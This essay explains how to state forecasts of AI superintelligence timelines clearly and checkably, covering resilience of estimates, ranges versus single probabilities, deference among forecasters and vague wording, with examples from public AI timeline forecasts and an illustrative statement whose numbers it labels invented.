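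Tetlock and colleagues propose "reputational bets", in which opposing camps stake their reputations rather than money. The camps agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds and by how much, and are then held publicly accountable for whether they changed them. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried the first part, identifying the evidence in advance, with 22 people who disagreed about the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100. The worried group put the risk at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates the most. Two forecasters could do the same for ASI by writing down today what they would believe if there were no Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027.

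## Stating confidence honestly

A forecaster who gives 50% to heads on a fair coin and 50% to ASI by 2030 should find the same bets attractive on both, if money will be equally useful whatever the outcome. But almost nothing anyone could learn before the toss would change the coin forecast, while one report from inside an AI company could move the ASI forecast to 30% or 80%. The coin forecast is more resilient, meaning that plausible new evidence would move it less.

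### Resilience

Evidence can make an estimate more resilient without changing it. Suppose someone has a bent coin and no idea which side it favors. Laplace's rule gives heads a 50% chance, and one toss that lands heads raises that to 67%. After 1,000 tosses, half of them heads, the rule gives 50% again, but another head raises it only to 50.05%.

A forecaster can state the resilience of an ASI estimate as the typical size of the change they expect in it over the next year. Suppose someone at 50% sees a 25% chance that the year's news will move them to 80%, a 25% chance that it will move them to 20%, and a 50% chance of no change. The average is still 50%, but the typical (root-mean-square) change is √(0.5 × 0.3²), or about 21 percentage points. For the probability of heads on a coin known to be fair, the typical change is zero. The difference matters to anyone who could wait a year before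 deciding, because waiting for news is only useful if the news might change the decision.

People with the same probability can also react very differently to the same news. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR's report on Anthropic is evidence about how soon AI will automate AI research, but not about whether a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would lead easily to TED-AI. People with long timelines usually doubt that it would, for example because AI would still need data from fields outside AI research.

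Suppose two people each give ASI by 2030 a 20% chance and agree that it requires a SAR. The first thinks there is a 25% chance of a SAR arriving in time and, if one does, an 80% chance of ASI by 2030. The second puts the chance of a SAR in time at 80% and the chance of ASI given one at 25%. If a SAR appeared tomorrow, the first would raise their estimate of ASI by 2030 to about 80%, and the second only to about 25%.

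A forecast's past revisions are a rough guide to its resilience. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Eli Lifland's median date for AGI was 2060 in 2021, 2050 in July 2022, 2038 in January 2024 and 2031 in April 2025. By November 2025 it had moved later again, to 2035. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues felt "somewhat more confident" because their modelling and evidence had improved. Less than three months later, his median for SAR moved from about 2030 to 2027.

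Estimates can change without new evidence. A commenter on the April 2026 update by Kokotajlo and colleagues first placed their own views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After looking at their numbers more carefully, the commenter found that these were close to Lifland's and admitted that their views "aren't that stable on reflection".

More data should reduce forecasters' uncertainty on average, but it can also increase it. When a reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data would reduce the uncertainty about when an Automated Coder arrives, the project replied that it should in expectation, "or else we're messing something up". If progress disappointed, though, the uncertainty could grow, because the probability would spread over more years in the distribution's long right tail.

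### One number or a range

In August 2026, a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog asked why Kokotajlo's probability of TED-AI by the end of 2027 had fallen from 25% to 23%. By November, the group was giving a 35–65% chance of TED-AI by the same date. A two-point change looks too precise beside a revision of that size, which may seem a reason for forecasters to give only a range.

Advocates of imprecise probabilities say that someone with thin evidence shouldn't have a single credence. They represent a belief as a set of probabilities that the evidence allows, and update each one by Bayes' rule. This approach seems to suit ASI, because reasonable people start from base rates that differ severalfold and no evidence settles which is right. On this view, someone who reports a single figure such as 23% is presenting arbitrary choices as knowledge.

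The main objection is that people have to act. The philosopher Adam Elga devised a pair of bets to make the point, adapted here to ASI:

| Bet | ASI arrives by the deadline | It doesn't | Worth taking if the probability is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lose $10 | Win $15 | Below 60% |
| B | Win $15 | Lose $10 | Above 40% |

Anyone with a single probability will want at least one of these bets, and taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Someone whose range is 20–70% can't say that either bet is better than not betting, because each loses money on average at one end of the range. If they may refuse any such bet, they may refuse both and give up a certain $5.

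Defenders of ranges answer that a sensible person would consider the two bets together. That works if the person knows both are coming, but decisions about AI rarely come in pairs. A better defence is that many decisions would be the same for any probability in the range. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* advises against any plan that depends on superintelligence either arriving or not arriving in 2027, and someone can follow that advice without choosing between 20% and 45%.

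Evidence also narrows a wide range slowly, or not at all. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 6 turns a range of 5–50% into one of 24–86%, which is wider than before. A range of 0–100% stays at 0–100% whatever the evidence. Ranges are also difficult to score. A proper scoring rule needs a single number, and whether or not ASI arrives by 2030, the outcome can't show that the probability was inside someone's range.

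Someone who doesn't want to give an exact figure can still give a useful upper or lower limit. The newsletter Telling the Future quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. The newsletter's author thinks it is lower than that. Neither gives an exact figure, but a reader can see that they disagree. On whether a singularity is approaching, the author writes only "I don't know", which could mean 2% or 60%.

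A range needs a label because it can mean several things. On its own, the "35–65%" that Lifland and colleagues gave for TED-AI could be the spread between the authors' individual estimates, the imprecision of a shared view, or the range in which they expect their estimate to stay. These meanings have different consequences. For example, if the authors individually gave 35%, 50% and 65%, each would accept different bets.

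The most useful practice is to give one probability, say how resilient it is to new evidence, and list what would change it. Readers can use the probability to place bets and score the forecast, and the other information to judge how much to trust its precision.

### Model output and the final forecast

A model's output follows from its assumptions, while a forecaster's all-things-considered forecast also allows for errors in the model and for other people's views. In April 2025, two versions of the model published with *AI 2027* gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for the arrival of a superhuman coder. Lifland's own median was 2030, partly because he thought the model might be flawed or missing important factors.

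His adjustments sometimes make the dates earlier. According to the AI Futures Project, his January 2026 median for an Automated Coder was about a year and a half later than his model's, but his median for TED-AI was about a year and a half earlier, because the model left out automated hardware research and wider economic automation. So the gap between his two medians was about three years shorter than the model's.

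A simple way to make such an adjustment is to average over whether the model is any good. If a model gives ASI by 2030 a 60% chance, and a forecaster has 70% confidence in it and would otherwise say 15%, the final forecast is

0.70 × 60% + 0.30 × 15% = 46.5%.

The forecaster should publish both figures. Other people need the 60% to check the model, and the 46.5% to know what its author believes.

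Setting every input in a model to its median can also produce a date that looks like the model's median forecast but is quite different from the median of many simulations. Suppose ASI requires two steps, one after the other, and each independently has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking five. The median for each step is one year, so the median inputs give a total of two years. But there is only a 36% chance that both steps take one year, and the true median total is six years.

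### When forecasters defer to each other

It is sensible for forecasters to take each other's views into account, but doing so makes their final forecasts less informative as a group than they look. Suppose Anna and Ben both start at 20%. Anna finds evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 and moves to 50%. Ben has no evidence of his own, but he trusts Anna and moves to 50% too. If Anna then hears Ben's figure, mistakes it for independent confirmation and multiplies her odds by 4 again, she reaches 80%, even though the evidence still supports only 50%.

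Lifland and Kokotajlo have been unusually open about why their forecasts changed. Lifland thinks his median moved from 2038 to 2035 in 2024 at least partly because he was spending time around people with shorter timelines. Kokotajlo moved from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic convinced him. Scott Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project and sides with Lifland's later dates over Kokotajlo's. Treating the three men's views as independent therefore counts some of Lifland's reasoning more than once.

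A forecaster does better to be persuaded by another forecaster's argument than to copy their number, because the argument can be checked. But the two forecasts will still fail together if the argument is wrong. Forecasters can help by writing down their own estimate before they hear anyone else's, and publishing it beside their final one. Anyone who averages forecasts should use the earlier estimates.

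### What three public statements let a reader check

*AI 2027* became famous for a date earlier than its authors' medians. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By publication that median had moved later, though nearly all the team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* said at the launch that Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and the others' were later. It called the story an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was about a 20% chance of events moving that fast. But the scenario's own introduction, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, described it as "our best guess", which many people would take to mean a central estimate.

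The confusion returned when the group published its new model. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), a Romanian article based on one in the Guardian, said that Kokotajlo had changed his mind. It reported that fully autonomous coding, previously expected in 2027, would now probably come in the early 2030s, and superintelligence in 2034.

In its January 2026 correction, the AI Futures Project objected that several newspapers had compared its old most likely year with the date its new model gave for median inputs. Some, including the Guardian, had also attributed dates based on Lifland's inputs to Kokotajlo, because the project's website displayed those dates by default. Measured by his median both times, Kokotajlo's forecast for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030. The group admitted that it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new most likely year very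 prominently.

Readers can check *AI 2027*'s monthly predictions against events, as its authors have done. But readers can't tell from the title year how confident the authors were, because a most likely year might have a 15% or a 60% chance.

Alexander's forecast of June 2026 is easier to use. He gives AGI, by his knowledge-work definition, a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He thinks it might come earlier mainly because AI could speed up its own development, though he calls this one of the biggest blank spots in his thinking. It could come later if computing power runs short around 2028, if AI can't learn continuously, or if progress gets harder near the top of the human range, where there is less training data. Part of the remaining 25% covers the possibility that he is "fundamentally wrong about everything".

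In a footnote, he says all this assumes no nuclear war or similar catastrophe and no international pause. The assumption about a pause matters because he gives a 40% chance that the US and China will agree to a well-designed one before AI reaches a point of no return.

He doesn't state a probability for ASI by 2030, but a reader can estimate one. He gives a 25% chance that AI will surpass the top human geniuses in 90% of fields within one year of AGI, and a 50% chance within four years. If AGI arrives by the end of 2027, about three years remain before the end of 2030, and interpolating gives roughly a 40% chance that three years is enough. That contributes 10 percentage points, and later arrivals of AGI add about three more. The total of about 13% may be too low because it assumes that the time until AGI and the time from AGI to ASI are independent.

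His quartiles also imply that if 2027 ends without AGI and nothing else has altered his view, his median should move from 2034 to about 2039. They may be inconsistent with his claim that AGI in 2031 is his modal scenario. He gives as much probability to the year and a half to the end of 2027 as to the next seven years combined, so 2027 looks like the most likely single year. He may just mean that AGI in 2031 is a typical scenario.

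Company leaders often make less specific claims. Late in 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote, "Superintelligence is arriving." The passages quoted by the news site Common Dreams include warnings about AI "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field", but no probability, deadline or test. Wang could still say superintelligence was arriving if it hadn't appeared by 2035. The statistician Will Fithian complained that Wang didn't say whether Meta would slow down, which readers could have checked.

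Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 is better because it has a date. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but argues that the prediction should have been more precise and included earlier milestones. The article had to propose a test for powerful AI before explaining why such AI had only about a 6% chance of arriving by early 2027.

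### Incentives, selection and vague words

People who run AI companies gain when investors believe that superintelligence is close, though the same belief can bring regulation. Advocates also have a motive to predict early dates. Lifland and colleagues called for a pause in the post that announced their shorter timelines, and an early date makes a pause sound more urgent. But people who sincerely expect ASI soon are also more likely to campaign about it, so advocacy alone doesn't show bias. In 2025 the group changed its forecast to later dates, which counts in its favour because the change weakened its case and brought headlines about a change of mind.

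Selection can distort the debate even if everyone is honest, because people who think ASI is near are more likely to spend their careers studying it. In 2021, Lifland adjusted for this by discounting the short timelines common among people working on AI safety, and his median was 2060. A year later he wrote that he had "badly underestimated progress" on two AI tests, and moved his median to 2050. The bias he suspected may have been real, but he couldn't infer its size from its direction.

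Reputation can pull estimates towards whatever sounds respectable. Suppose a forecaster wants a good Brier score but also pays a penalty, *k* times the squared distance between the published figure and the accepted view *c*. If they believe *p*, the best figure to publish is

(p + k × c) / (1 + k).

Someone who believes 40% when the accepted view is 10%, and cares half as much about fitting in as about accuracy (k = 0.5), would best balance the two aims by publishing 30%. Readers then see a less extreme forecast than the person believes, and the accepted view looks better supported than it is.

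Alexander is candid about this pressure. He reports a 20% chance that AI will destroy humanity whether or not a pause is possible, although he thinks the true figures are a few points apart. He says people "get mad" at probabilities as specific as 18%, and admits he may be attached to 20% because it doesn't sound too high or too low.

Words leave even more room for interpretation. In 1951, American intelligence analysts called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, asked the colleagues who had agreed on that wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked with Kokotajlo and colleagues on the timelines forecast for *AI 2027*, similarly says it put "significant probability" on "soon", so readers have to guess both the probability and the date.

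The November 2026 update says SAR will "likely" arrive in 2027, which could mean 55% or 85%. Its headline says the intelligence explosion "will" happen that year. Forecasters who express their confidence in words should also give the number.

### A worked statement

All the numbers in this statement, including those in the table, are invented.

> **Issued 31 December 2026.** There is a 25% chance that ASI, meaning AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, will exist by 31 December 2030. A system that exists only inside a company counts. Five named judges, two of them sceptics, will decide by majority vote before the end of 2032. The forecast takes everything into account, including a 25% chance of a deliberate slowdown lasting at least a year. The probability of ASI is 30% without such a slowdown and 10% with one. A simulation that leaves out slowdowns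 gives 38%, which seems too high because it treats research as easier to automate than it probably is. The estimate is this high mainly because AI already speeds up AI research and agents can do longer tasks each year. It isn't higher mainly because experiments need time and chips, and AI is less reliable at work a computer can't check. By the end of 2027, the estimate could plausibly be anywhere between 7% and 60%.

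| Possible observation by the end of 2027 | Chance of it | Estimate if it happens | Estimate if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Superhuman AI Researcher exists | 20% | 57% | 17% |
| The US and China agree to limit AI development for several years | 10% | 7% | 27% |
| Outside assessors find that AI speeds up progress at the leading companies by less than 1.2x | 20% | 13% | 28% |

Each row averages to the current estimate, and the typical change in the first row is 16 percentage points. Readers shouldn't add changes from different rows, because the events affect one another. For example, an agreement between the US and China early in 2027 would make a Superhuman AI Researcher that year less likely. If 2027 ends without a Superhuman AI Researcher and the forecaster still says 25%, readers can ask what other evidence offset the expected eight-point drop.
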